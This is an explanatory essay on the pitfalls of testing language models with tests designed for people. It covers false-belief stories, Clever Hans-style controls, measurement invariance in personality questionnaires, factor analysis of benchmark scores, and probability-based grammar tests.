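# Testing language models without assuming they work like people

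## What tests made for people assume about the test-taker

Researchers routinely give language models tests written for people, such as IQ puzzles, bar exams and the short stories that developmental psychologists tell young children. These tests rely on facts about people that their makers seldom need to state. For example, a person who can define a concept can usually use it, and a person who solves a problem once can usually solve it again with different names and numbers. Experiments are needed to find out whether the same is true of a language model. Heaven (2023), in *Large language models aren’t people*, quotes Laura Weidinger, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, as saying that psychological tests "rely on many assumptions that may not hold" when a language model takes them.

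### Language models and benchmarks

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. These pieces, called tokens, are short words and fragments of longer ones. After the words "The capital of France is", a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a good model gives "Paris" most of the probability. To extend the user's text, called the prompt, the software picks one token, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The software can pick the most probable token every time or draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, in which case the same prompt may produce different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary.

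Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a huge collection of books, web pages and computer code. This produces a base model, which does little except continue text, so it may well follow a question with another question. Developers then reward helpful, correct or well-formed replies, which turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning effort is the amount of such text that a model may produce.

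Testers can collect two kinds of evidence from a language model. They can read the answer it writes, or they can look up the probability it gives to each possible answer before it writes anything, which no examiner can do with a child.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Its makers usually want to measure something wider than performance on those questions, such as medical knowledge or reasoning. Construct validity is how well a test measures that wider knowledge or ability. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, gives an example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a keynote at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. A benchmark for analogical reasoning is valid to the extent that a good score on it predicts good analogical reasoning elsewhere.

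One common threat to validity is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Heaven reports that Horace He, a machine-learning engineer, gave GPT-4 problems from a programming-contest website. The model solved all ten from before 2021, when its training data ended, and none of the ten from after. The later problems may also have been harder, but that would not easily explain a drop from ten to zero.

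### Ability, score and two kinds of bias

Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what a system can do under fair conditions, from performance, which is what it did on one test. They learned to make this distinction partly by studying infants. Jean Piaget observed that babies under about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they do not understand that hidden objects still exist. Mitchell notes that many later researchers disagree. The baby may know where the toy is but forget to look for it, or may lack the coordination to lift the cloth and grasp the toy. Memory and coordination are auxiliary demands of the task, meaning things it requires besides the ability being tested.

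A tester can overestimate or underestimate a model's abilities. Anthropomorphic bias is crediting a model with a human-like ability without sufficient evidence. Anthropocentric bias, a term from the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf, is denying a model an ability because it fails under conditions that suit people, or because it succeeds by a method that people do not use. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that the people in a comparison may get instructions and practice trials, while the model gets only the question.

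*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) measures how common anthropomorphic wording is in the abstracts of research papers. The method replaces a phrase such as "language model" with a blank, and a program estimates whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". An abstract counts as anthropomorphic if "he" or "she" fits better in at least one sentence. Among computer-science abstracts about language models, the share rose from over 40% in January 2023 to 48% by December 2024. Among all computer-science abstracts that mention a system, a network or a model, it rose from 34% to 40%. In an older archive of papers on language processing, it rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022.

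These figures measure vocabulary, and a researcher may write that a model "knows" something purely as shorthand. Ibrahim and Cheng also grant that comparisons with people have been fruitful, but they worry about the assumptions that come with such words, including the assumption that testers should measure a model's capabilities in human-like ways.

### The control that caught Clever Hans

Psychologists met the same problem with a horse. In 1904, admirers of a German horse called Clever Hans hailed him as the first thinking animal. Hans tapped out answers with a hoof when people asked him to do a sum or name the composer of a piece of music. Sceptics suspected that his trainer was signalling to him, but Hans performed just as well when the trainer was away, and an official study that year declared his abilities genuine.

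The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied whether the person asking knew the answer. Hans failed when the questioner did not know it, and also when he could not see the questioner's face. The horse had been watching for tiny changes of expression that showed when to stop tapping. Pfungst could not suppress these changes even when he tried.

Sending the trainer away had tested only for fraud. A horse that could add and a horse that could read faces would both have passed. If the questioner didn't know the answer, only the horse that could add would pass. A behavioural probe is a test item of this kind, designed so that rival explanations of success predict different answers.

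Mitchell retells the story and draws six principles for testing machines from research on animals and infants. Researchers should be aware of their tendency to see human traits in what they study. They should be sceptical of every hypothesis, including their own, and run controls for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour. Mitchell considers this principle perhaps the most important, and people who evaluate AI largely ignore it. Researchers should also vary the test items to see whether success carries over, investigate the mechanism behind a result, and distinguish performance from competence. Finally, they should analyse failures and welcome negative results.

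### The false-belief story

The results of one test for young children depend heavily on who takes it. In the early 1980s the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy named Maxi, who helps his mother put chocolate in a blue cupboard and then goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a green cupboard. The children were asked where Maxi would look for it when he came home. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

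A child who goes only by where the chocolate is will point to green, while one who keeps track of what Maxi saw will point to blue. Psychologists take pointing to blue as evidence of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and other mental states to people and use them to predict what those people will do.

Psychologists have reasons for inferring so much from where a child points in a false-belief test. Children tend to get the same result when they retake it, and those who pass tend to be better at other social skills, such as detecting lies and avoiding tactless remarks. But psychologists disagree about what the test demands. Some hold that toddlers under two can pass once the experimenter removes the complicated language, which would make language an auxiliary demand. Others reply that only the versions with language test an understanding of false belief.

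### Kosinski's stories and Ullman's changes

In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported that language models could pass such tests. In one of the stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", cannot see inside and reads the label. Kosinski gave GPT-3.5 the story and the beginning of a sentence, then recorded the probabilities of the next word. The model gave "popcorn" a probability of 100% when the sentence was about what Sam would see on opening the bag, and "chocolate" 99% when it was about what Sam believed was inside.

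Within weeks, Ullman (2023) changed the story in small ways in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In each new version, Sam has good reason to think the bag holds popcorn, or at least no reason to think it holds chocolate. Ullman gave the model two sentences to complete, one about what Sam believes and one in which Sam is delighted to have found the bag and "loves eating" something.

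| Story | Probability of "chocolate" after "She believes that the bag is full of" | Probability of "chocolate" after "She loves eating" |
|---|---|---|
| Kosinski's original | 99% | 82% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A trusted friend has told Sam about the popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | 87% | 63% |

The values in the first column hardly change, although the right answer has changed in every row below the top one. GPT-3.5 made a similar mistake on a story in which Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. Asked where Mark would think the cat was, it gave the basket a probability of 99%, although Mark had moved the cat himself. Ullman concludes that the model had probably not acquired a theory of mind, and compares it to a machine that answers a hundred small multiplications correctly but fails completely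 on 213 times 261. Averaging those results to report 99% success at multiplication would be misleading, because the one failure suggests that the machine had memorised the small products.

The results in the second column are less clear-cut. With the transparent bag, the model favoured popcorn, at 58%. An earlier version of Ullman's paper had reported a failure there too, but a stray double space in the prompt had made the model answer chocolate. A double space cannot affect a child who hears the story. Passes and failures on a single prompt should both be read with caution, because either may depend on typography.

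Kosinski replied that the counterexamples came from only two of the forty tasks, and that a few chosen failures do not show how often a model fails. He also argued that failures can have irrelevant causes. Disadvantaged children once failed an intelligence test item because they did not know the word "regatta". Similarly, a model that fails a task about a transparent bag may lack the concept of transparency and still be able to reason about beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) later found support for this in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. They changed the transparent-container story step by step, testing one hypothesis about the errors each time, and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A sceptic can answer that working out what people know from what they see is itself a large part of theory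 of mind.

The criticism also led Kosinski (2023) to improve the test. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* paired every false-belief story with three true-belief controls, in which the character looks inside the container, the label is correct, or someone tells the character the truth. A model that always assumes the character is mistaken will pass the original and fail the controls. Each of the four stories also appeared with contents and label swapped, and each of the resulting eight came with two prompts, one about the facts and one about the belief. To solve a task, a model had to get all sixteen prompts right. One of the GPT-3.5 models, which had solved 90% of the original tasks, fell to 60% when Kosinski rewrote the stories and to 20% when he added the controls. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of six-year-olds in earlier studies. Those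 studies mostly graded children more leniently, so the comparison may underrate the model.

Kosinski gives three remaining explanations for the 75%. The model may have recalled similar stories from its training data, used an unknown pattern in the language that reveals the answer, or tracked what the characters know. The controls make the first two less likely but don't rule them out. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a reply to the published article, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) ask for the further controls that researchers use with animals and infants, particularly for associative learning (learning which things tend to go together).

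In the first version, Kosinski posed a dilemma. If models pass the tests, either they have a theory of mind or the tests do not measure it. Ullman rejects this choice because a test can be valid for children and invalid for models, given what else we know about the two. Children have had orders of magnitude less language to learn from, and there is reason to think that they are built differently from models. The argument is sound but incomplete, since anyone who relies on it must also say what evidence would count in a model's favour. Otherwise, no behaviour ever could. Ullman is aware of this difficulty but still declined to publish a systematic set of variations, arguing that developers could then train models on it.

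### People on the same changes

Ullman assumed that people would cope with the changed stories. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. On ordinary false-belief stories, both the people and the models in their study scored at or near the maximum, even on newly written items. On stories with changes like Ullman's, GPT models again did poorly, but a separate group of 757 people also failed on half of the changes. Ullman's argument lacked a human baseline, meaning the results of people who took the same test under stated conditions. Adding one weakens the claim that such failures set models apart. The experiment does not show why people and models failed. Both may have followed a familiar script, or may have overlooked the physics of glass and plastic.

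The same study contains an example of each bias. One of its tests concerns tactless remarks. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that the curtains in Jill's new house are horrible, just after Jill has put them up. The question is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 scored well below people, but almost all the wrong answers from the GPT models were that the story did not give enough information, and only two out of 349 were that Lisa knew. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 gave the expected answer every time. It had scored badly because it was too cautious to commit itself, but a tester might have concluded that it could not work out what Lisa knew.

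LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, had done better than people on the original question. The researchers then wrote follow-up stories that varied how likely it was that the speaker knew. The results suggested that the model leaned towards answering that the speaker did not know, whatever the story said. Ranking the two models by their original scores would have reversed the order that the follow-up supports.

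### Newer models, probabilities and mechanisms

Models newer than GPT-3.5 have also proved fragile. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, cite work from 2025 in which another team generated stories with varying entrances, exits, conversations and moves, and searched for the hard ones. GPT-4o answered 9% of these correctly and Llama-3.1-70B none. Because the stories were selected for difficulty, the figures show that weak spots exist but give little indication of how common they are.

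In a more even-handed test, Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave 17 models 192 versions of the false-belief story. The character sees the object move in only half of them. The researchers compared the probabilities of the two locations as the next word after a sentence such as "John thinks the wine is in the" or "John goes to get the wine from the", so no model had to answer a question. This method suits base models, which may fail an ordinary question because they have not been trained to answer questions. Van Duijn and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, cite the experiment in arguing that such a model's probabilities may show a competence that the model cannot show in the required format. The experiment supports only part of this argument. It found that the probabilities were sensitive to belief, but the researchers did not also ask the models the questions in the ordinary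 way, so the results do not show how many would have failed.

The study also found an odd effect of the word "thinks". The clearest figures come from OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. The researchers searched that data to make sure the test stories were not in it. With "thinks" in the sentence, the 13-billion-parameter base model was right on 94% of the false-belief stories and 19% of the true-belief ones. With "goes to get" instead, it was right on 54% and 90%. The word "thinks" seems to make the model more likely to choose the place where the object is not. A plausible reason is that people mostly say "Alex thinks" when Alex may be wrong, and seldom when everyone knows Alex is right.

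A tester who used only false-belief stories with "thinks" would have reported a near-perfect theory of mind. It would also be premature to conclude that the model only reacts to a word. Kouwenhoven and colleagues say that their results do not rule out genuine reasoning about beliefs, which the word may interfere with, and they note that the verb affects people in similar ways. Adults also find the true-belief stories somewhat harder, though the gap is far smaller than in models. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), which also scored models by the odds they gave to the two locations, found the reverse overall, as models were more accurate when the character should know where the object is. Which stories are harder evidently depends on the models and the wording.

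The comparison with people has shifted with stronger models. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can plan and act to create beliefs in others. On its false-belief tasks, people succeeded about 55% of the time and GPT-5 (2025) about 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 48% of the time, which is not clearly different from the human rate, and the older Claude 3.5 Haiku never succeeded. Adults understand false beliefs, so their 55% success rate suggests that the tasks require much more than that understanding, and GPT-5's lead may come from planning as much as from any understanding of other minds.

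Behaviour alone may not show what a model is doing, and Sahin and colleagues looked at the mechanism. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 1,920 attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They recorded each head's output on one story, substituted it for the same head's output on a matched story, and measured how much the answer shifted. One group of heads in the middle layers responded to whether a character's belief still matched the facts. Another group in later layers retrieved the word for the answer.

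The researchers then ran the procedure on two tasks that don't involve minds. In one, the model must say what a photograph shows after the object in it has moved. The other uses Python code, where a line can either copy a list or give the same list a second name. A later change to the original list also appears under the second name but not in the copy. Largely the same middle heads mattered in all three tasks. The pattern of their effects correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and at 0.90 between beliefs and code. An adjustment to these heads computed from photograph stories even shifted the answers to belief stories slightly more than one computed from belief stories did. Adjustments computed from belief stories carried over to code more weakly, with 36% of the effect of adjustments computed from code.

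This result is hard to explain as recitation of remembered Maxi stories, because the Python task contains no story. A general mechanism for detecting outdated records explains it better, though the model may also have belief-specific parts that the experiment did not isolate. The human brain seems to work differently, because one region responds substantially more to false beliefs than to false photographs, although researchers dispute what that means. Denying the model any theory of mind because of this difference alone would be anthropocentric bias. It would be anthropomorphic bias to predict that the model will behave like a person in other social situations, since the general mechanism gives no reason to expect that. The finding comes from simple story templates and was partially replicated in one other open model, Gemma-2-27B-it.

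### Eight assumptions

A psychologist who tests a child on Maxi's chocolate can ignore most of these possibilities. Ignoring them with a language model can make the model look worse than it is, if it encodes information it cannot report, or better, if it can define concepts it cannot use. Researchers have tested eight such assumptions.

1. A score means the same for a model as it does for a person, a property that psychologists call measurement invariance.
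2. What a system knows, it can report when someone asks.
3. Logically equivalent versions of a task are equally hard.
4. A right answer survives rewording.
5. Success on typical cases shows that the system has learned the structure behind them.
6. Whoever can define a concept can use it.
7. A right answer came from the rule that the test-maker intended.
8. What is easy for people is easy for models, and what a model did once it can do again.

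## Intelligence and personality tests given to language models

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's results on the SAT, the GRE and other exams with those of human candidates. Other researchers have given language models IQ tests and personality questionnaires. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that it is an error to conclude from a high score on such a test that a model is intelligent or agreeable. A human test may produce a score even if the model lacks the trait being tested, just as a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may display a number even though the arm has no pulse.

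### How a personality test gets its meaning

A personality score means something because psychologists first studied people extensively. The Big Five Inventory, a widely used questionnaire, is based on the theory that five traits account for many of the differences in how people think, feel and behave: open-mindedness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, which is a tendency towards negative emotions. Test makers write statements, called items, that people high in a trait should agree with. One item for open-mindedness describes someone who "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Respondents rate each item from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly).

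The test-makers then choose a population, in this case English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and give the items to a sample of it. They check whether the answers correlate as the theory predicts, replace items that don't fit and try again, usually setting some answers aside for a final check. A score can describe an individual and help predict what they will do only after these steps.

Nobody can observe a trait directly, so psychologists infer it from the answers with a measurement model. In its simplest form, the model is:

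X_i = α_i + λ_i·ξ + ε_i

X_i is a person's answer to item i, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is that person's true level of the trait. The factor loading, λ_i, is how much the answer tends to rise when the trait rises by one unit. α_i is the expected answer of someone whose trait level is zero, which psychologists usually set at the population average. ε_i is noise, which includes everything else that affects the answer, such as mood or a misread word. For an extraversion item with α_i = 3 and λ_i = 0.6, people of average extraversion should give a mean answer of 3, and people two units above average should give a mean answer of 4.2.

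Factor analysis estimates the loadings without observing ξ. Two items that depend on the same trait will correlate. If the trait and the answers are each scaled to have a variance of 1, the expected correlation is the product of the two loadings, so items with loadings of 0.6 and 0.5 should correlate at 0.30. Factor analysis finds the loadings that best reproduce the correlations among all the items.

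The values used to score a personality questionnaire come from people. When a language model fills in the questionnaire, the scoring rule still produces a profile, but the items may relate to the traits differently, as happens between human cultures when a word has different meanings. The traits may also be the wrong ones for models. Psychologists derived the Big Five by studying people, who have bodies and live among other people, and models may differ from one another in quite different ways.

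### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have long had to ask whether a questionnaire works equally well for men and women, or for native and non-native speakers. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same trait level give the same spread of answers whichever group they belong to. In symbols:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

F is the distribution of the answers X, y is a trait level and g is a group. Among people who are equally extraverted, for example, the distribution of answers should be the same in every group.

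Researchers can test for invariance by fitting the measurement model to both groups and comparing α, λ and the noise. If any of these differ by a statistically significant amount, researchers can reject invariance. A weaker property, metric invariance, requires only the loadings (λ) to match. It does not justify comparing average scores, because if α is half a point higher in one group, that group will score half a point higher at the same trait level. Comparing language models with people is unjustified without full invariance, and even full invariance would not prove that language models have personalities.

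To illustrate the problem, Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 60 items of the Big Five Inventory a hundred times, at a temperature that let its answers vary. They treated the hundred runs as a hundred respondents and estimated the loadings with principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. They compared the results for the item about being inventive with published figures for 470 people.

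| Trait | Loading in people | Loading in GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| Extraversion | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Agreeableness | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The item should load at least 0.3 on open-mindedness and less on the other traits. It does in people, but none of GPT-4's loadings reaches 0.3. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, which is 36% for people and about 6% for GPT-4. Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot use this item to measure a model's personality, whatever the cause of the mismatch.

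The result shows that a hundred runs of GPT-4 do not behave like a hundred people, but it is weaker evidence about GPT-4 itself. People differ in open-mindedness, whereas runs of one model may differ only in which tokens the software sampled. If a psychologist could ask one person the same questions a hundred times and erase the person's memory after each round, the person's open-mindedness would hardly vary. It would therefore explain hardly any of the variation in the answers to an item, even if the item measured it well. Some of the data fit this explanation. GPT-4 gave the same answer in all hundred runs to 18 of the 60 items, and the researchers had to leave those items out.

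Sühr and colleagues accept that treating a model as a population is debatable. They also report earlier experiments that created variation in other ways, such as by telling a model to answer as different characters, and did not find invariance either. The experiments with characters are harder to dismiss because the characters should differ in their traits.

### Averages that look human

Many studies skip this step and only compare a model's average scores with those of people. A crude strategy can produce a human-looking average because questionnaires contain reverse-scored items. An extraversion scale, for example, may include both "is talkative" and "is quiet". The scorer subtracts the answer to the second item from 6, so a high score always means more extraversion.

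Suppose a scale has eight items answered from 1 to 5, half of them reverse-scored, and a model answers 5 to every item. Four items score 5 and four score 1, for an average of 3.0. In the human sample that Sühr and colleagues cite, the averages for the five traits range from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's score looks like an ordinary person's. Any other constant answer c gives the same average, because half the items score c and half score 6 − c. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found this pattern in models trained to follow instructions.

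The individual answers would reveal the model's habit of agreeing, because it has strongly agreed both that it is talkative and that it is quiet. Test-makers include reverse-scored items partly to cancel out some people's habit of agreeing with everything. Here the cancelling hides the contradictions between the model's answers.

Sühr and colleagues also object that comparing averages can hardly count against the claim that models have personalities. The model appears to have a human-like personality if the averages match and an unusual one if they differ. They cite the psychologist Paul Meehl, who held that researchers should put a theory in "grave danger" of refutation.

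### Common factors in benchmark scores

Factor analysis needs test-takers who differ from one another, as language models do. Several researchers have therefore treated each model as one test-taker and looked for common factors in the benchmark scores of many models. The idea comes from research on human intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency as a general factor.

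In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, explained most of the differences in scores. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor, as in people, and a narrower one for knowledge and reading. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues note that the factors changed within months and attribute this to the changing set of models. The 2023 and 2024 studies also used different tests, which could explain some of the change.

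A general factor in language models' scores may mostly reflect model size. Larger models do better on almost every benchmark, so their scores would correlate even if the benchmarks had nothing else in common. Similarly, among children aged four to sixteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary and arithmetic because all three increase with age. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the factors in such studies are often little more than proxies for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Studies of people do not face this problem, because no comparable design variable predicts nearly all of people's scores.

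Kearns addresses this by including language models' size in the statistical model. Size helps predict a language model's abilities, and those abilities predict its benchmark scores, with an allowance for measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, this method fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis after accounting for complexity, and the dominant factor that had tracked size disappeared. It also predicted scores on a new kind of benchmark more accurately than a rival method that ignores measurement error. Language models therefore seem to differ in systematic ways that size alone does not explain.

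A factor that tracks model size may still reflect a real ability, since larger models can do more. But the correlations cannot show that this ability is intelligence in the human sense, because anything that improves with more training would produce them. Developers had also adapted many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard from a few originals, so counting each model as an independent subject, as one would count people, exaggerates the evidence. Finally, a factor describes how models differ from one another, which does not have to match any process inside a single model.

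Even two language models' scores on the same test may not be comparable. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on law would raise a model's average considerably, but it would be absurd to say that its general intelligence had risen.

### Rating the questions

Zhou and colleagues start from what each question demands. They wrote 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two rate how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Length matters because ten easy sums marked as a single question are harder to get right than one sum, although they require no better arithmetic. The researchers also record the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which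 is 75% for a question with four options.

Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, with a written description and three example questions for every level. GPT-4o used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 questions per scale and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good, though people outside the team might have agreed with it less.

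The researchers then measure a model's ability on each scale. For knowledge of natural science, for example, they keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher. They group these by level, calculate the share the model answers correctly at each level, and fit an S-shaped curve that falls as the level rises. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, that level was 4.3.

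The same model answered 62% of those questions correctly. If a tester added many copies of the hardest ones, the model's score would drop below 40%, but the share correct at each level would not change, so its ability would still be 4.3. Testing other models would not change its ability either, because the calculation uses only its own answers. Testers can compare a model's abilities with the demands of a new question. A model with an ability of 2 in logical reasoning will probably fail a question that demands level 4, even if its knowledge scores are high.

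To test how well the ratings predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program for each of 15 models that used a question's ratings to estimate the model's chance of answering it correctly. They compared it with two programs that used the question's text. One averaged the meanings of its words, and the other was a Llama model trained for the task. The table shows how often each program gave a higher chance to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.50. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

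| Questions to predict | From the ratings | From word meanings | From a trained Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks the trained Llama model did as well as the ratings, but both text-based programs lost more accuracy than the ratings did on new material. The ratings evidently capture something that carries over between benchmarks. They worked less well for some of the strongest models. On new benchmarks, the figure was 0.83 for GPT-4o but 0.71 for o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. The researchers attributed this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to make such models fail, and that shortage will be worse for the stronger models released since.

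The scales rely partly on human assumptions. The list of abilities draws on human psychology and on research into animals and AI, and the levels refer to people. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) should be able to answer a question of level l, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. The researchers based this rule on education statistics and did not give the questions to a sample of people.

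Zhou and colleagues suggest that the story of Sally and Anne, a false-belief test with much the same plot as the story of Maxi's chocolate, might be level 4 for understanding other minds. Under the rule, only one person in 1,000 should pass at that level, but most children over six do. The rule also stops working at level 11, which would mean one person in ten billion, more people than are alive. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of descriptions for levels 5 to 10, but a problem that nobody has solved has no definite place on such a scale.

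Unlike a comparison of average personality scores, this approach makes predictions that can turn out to be wrong. If the demands that make questions hard for people had no bearing on what is hard for models, the ratings would be unlikely to predict much on new benchmarks, but they predict a fair amount. This success shows that the ratings describe the questions well. However, the prediction program can combine the ratings, including those for length and unfamiliarity, in any way that works, so its success does not show that each of the 18 numbers in a model's profile measures a separate ability. It also does not show that level 4 means the same for a model as for a person, because no people took the test.

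### Useful scores without human traits

An exam written for people can still be a useful task for a model. A model that passes a law exam can answer the kind of question such exams contain, which is what some users need. But when a human candidate passes, a licensing board also infers that the candidate has related skills, and that inference may fail for a model. Sühr and colleagues mention a Wyoming judge who sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had invented. The incident shows misplaced trust in AI, although nothing connects that trust to exam scores.

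Sühr and colleagues also consider an argument by Moritz Hardt, a machine-learning researcher, that benchmarks drive progress because they rank models reliably. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the models' accuracy changed a great deal but their ranking stayed the same. Sühr and colleagues accept this argument for models with the same training data. But people have learned from very different material than models have, so a model that beats people on one exam may lose to them on another that looks similar.

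Supporters of questionnaires can point to the stability of the results. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models an 18-item questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive (having intentions, rather than being mechanical and indifferent). Each model took it ten times, and on average the models scored below a sample of 5,171 adults on all four scales. The researchers then repeated the test with every item reworded. The 32 new averages, one for each model on each scale, correlated at 0.99 with the original ones and differed by only 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The result therefore does not depend on the original wording, which may have been in the models' training data.

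A stable score does not necessarily measure the same thing in a model as in people. A model that gave the same answer to every item would also get the same score after rewording. The published figures in this study rule out one simple explanation, that the models were merely hedging. A model that stayed near the middle of the range would average about 2.5 on every scale. The human averages are 3.35 for good, 2.88 for safe, 3.83 for enticing and 3.01 for alive, so a hedging model would also score below people on all four, with the largest gap on enticing and the smallest on safe. The actual gap was largest on alive and smallest on enticing.

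Scores on the questionnaire also changed with training. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored within the human range on "good", "safe" and "alive", and the version trained further to act as an assistant scored significantly lower on all three. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that the scores reflect something real about them.

Researchers would have to test for measurement invariance to find out whether this is what psychologists measure in people, but eight related models are too few to estimate the loadings of 18 items. They would also need to know whether the scores predict behaviour. Lopez-Sola and colleagues looked for such a link with a second, longer survey, using various prompts to change the models' answers. The prompts that moved a model most towards moral relativism also tended to increase its safe responses to dangerous requests the most, with a correlation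 of 0.66. But the same shift correlated at 0.53 with refusals of harmless requests, so the researchers caution that it may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse.

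## Testing grammar by asking and by measuring probability

Adults who say "every child has studied" can usually tell a linguist that it is better English than "every child have studied". Linguists rely on this ability when they treat people's judgments as evidence of the grammar they have learned. Asking a language model the same question may be misleading. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that never saw the word "grammatical" in training. It could know as much about sentence structure as any other model but be unable to answer a question that used the word.

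### Two tests of one rule

Testers can check grammar without asking the model a question, by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences in a minimal pair. These sentences differ only in the feature under test, such as using "has" or "have". The model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the tokens before it. These products are tiny, so researchers take logarithms and add them up:

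log P(sentence) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + log P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + …

Here w₁ is the first token, and P(w₂ | w₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. The numbers below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Token | Probability with "has" | Logarithm | Probability with "have" | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every | 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.01 | −4.6 |
| child | 0.05 | −3.0 | 0.05 | −3.0 |
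| has / have | 0.04 | −3.2 | 0.002 | −6.2 |
| studied | 0.003 | −5.8 | 0.004 | −5.5 |
| Whole sentence | 0.00000006 | −16.6 | 0.000000004 | −19.3 |

The first two tokens contribute the same amount to both sentences, so the difference of 2.7 comes from the verb and what follows it. This difference means the grammatical sentence is about 15 times as probable, and the imaginary model therefore passes.

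The other method is to put both sentences in a prompt, number them 1 and 2, and ask which is better English. The tester then compares the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. To pass, the model has to interpret the question, compare the two sentences and match its choice to a number. These steps count as auxiliary demands because they aren't part of subject-verb agreement.

### How much asking hides

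In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared the two methods on 735 minimal pairs from two public collections, SyntaxGym and BLiMP. They tested three of Google's Flan-T5 models, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. They worded the question three ways and asked about single sentences as well as pairs.

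Measuring probability nearly always gave the best results. The few exceptions Hu and Levy list come from their tests of word prediction and plausibility, not from the grammar tests. Every model that scored above chance when asked did better when it saw both sentences than when it judged one alone. The models' answers matched the probabilities less closely as the question became less like predicting the next word.

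A preliminary experiment in Chinese had the opposite result. GPT-3.5 chose the right sentence in about 60% of pairs when measured by probability and about 80% when asked. Hu and Levy suggest that the model, which OpenAI had optimised for English, did better when asked because it had first read some Chinese in the prompt. If so, scoring a sentence without any context can be an auxiliary demand too.

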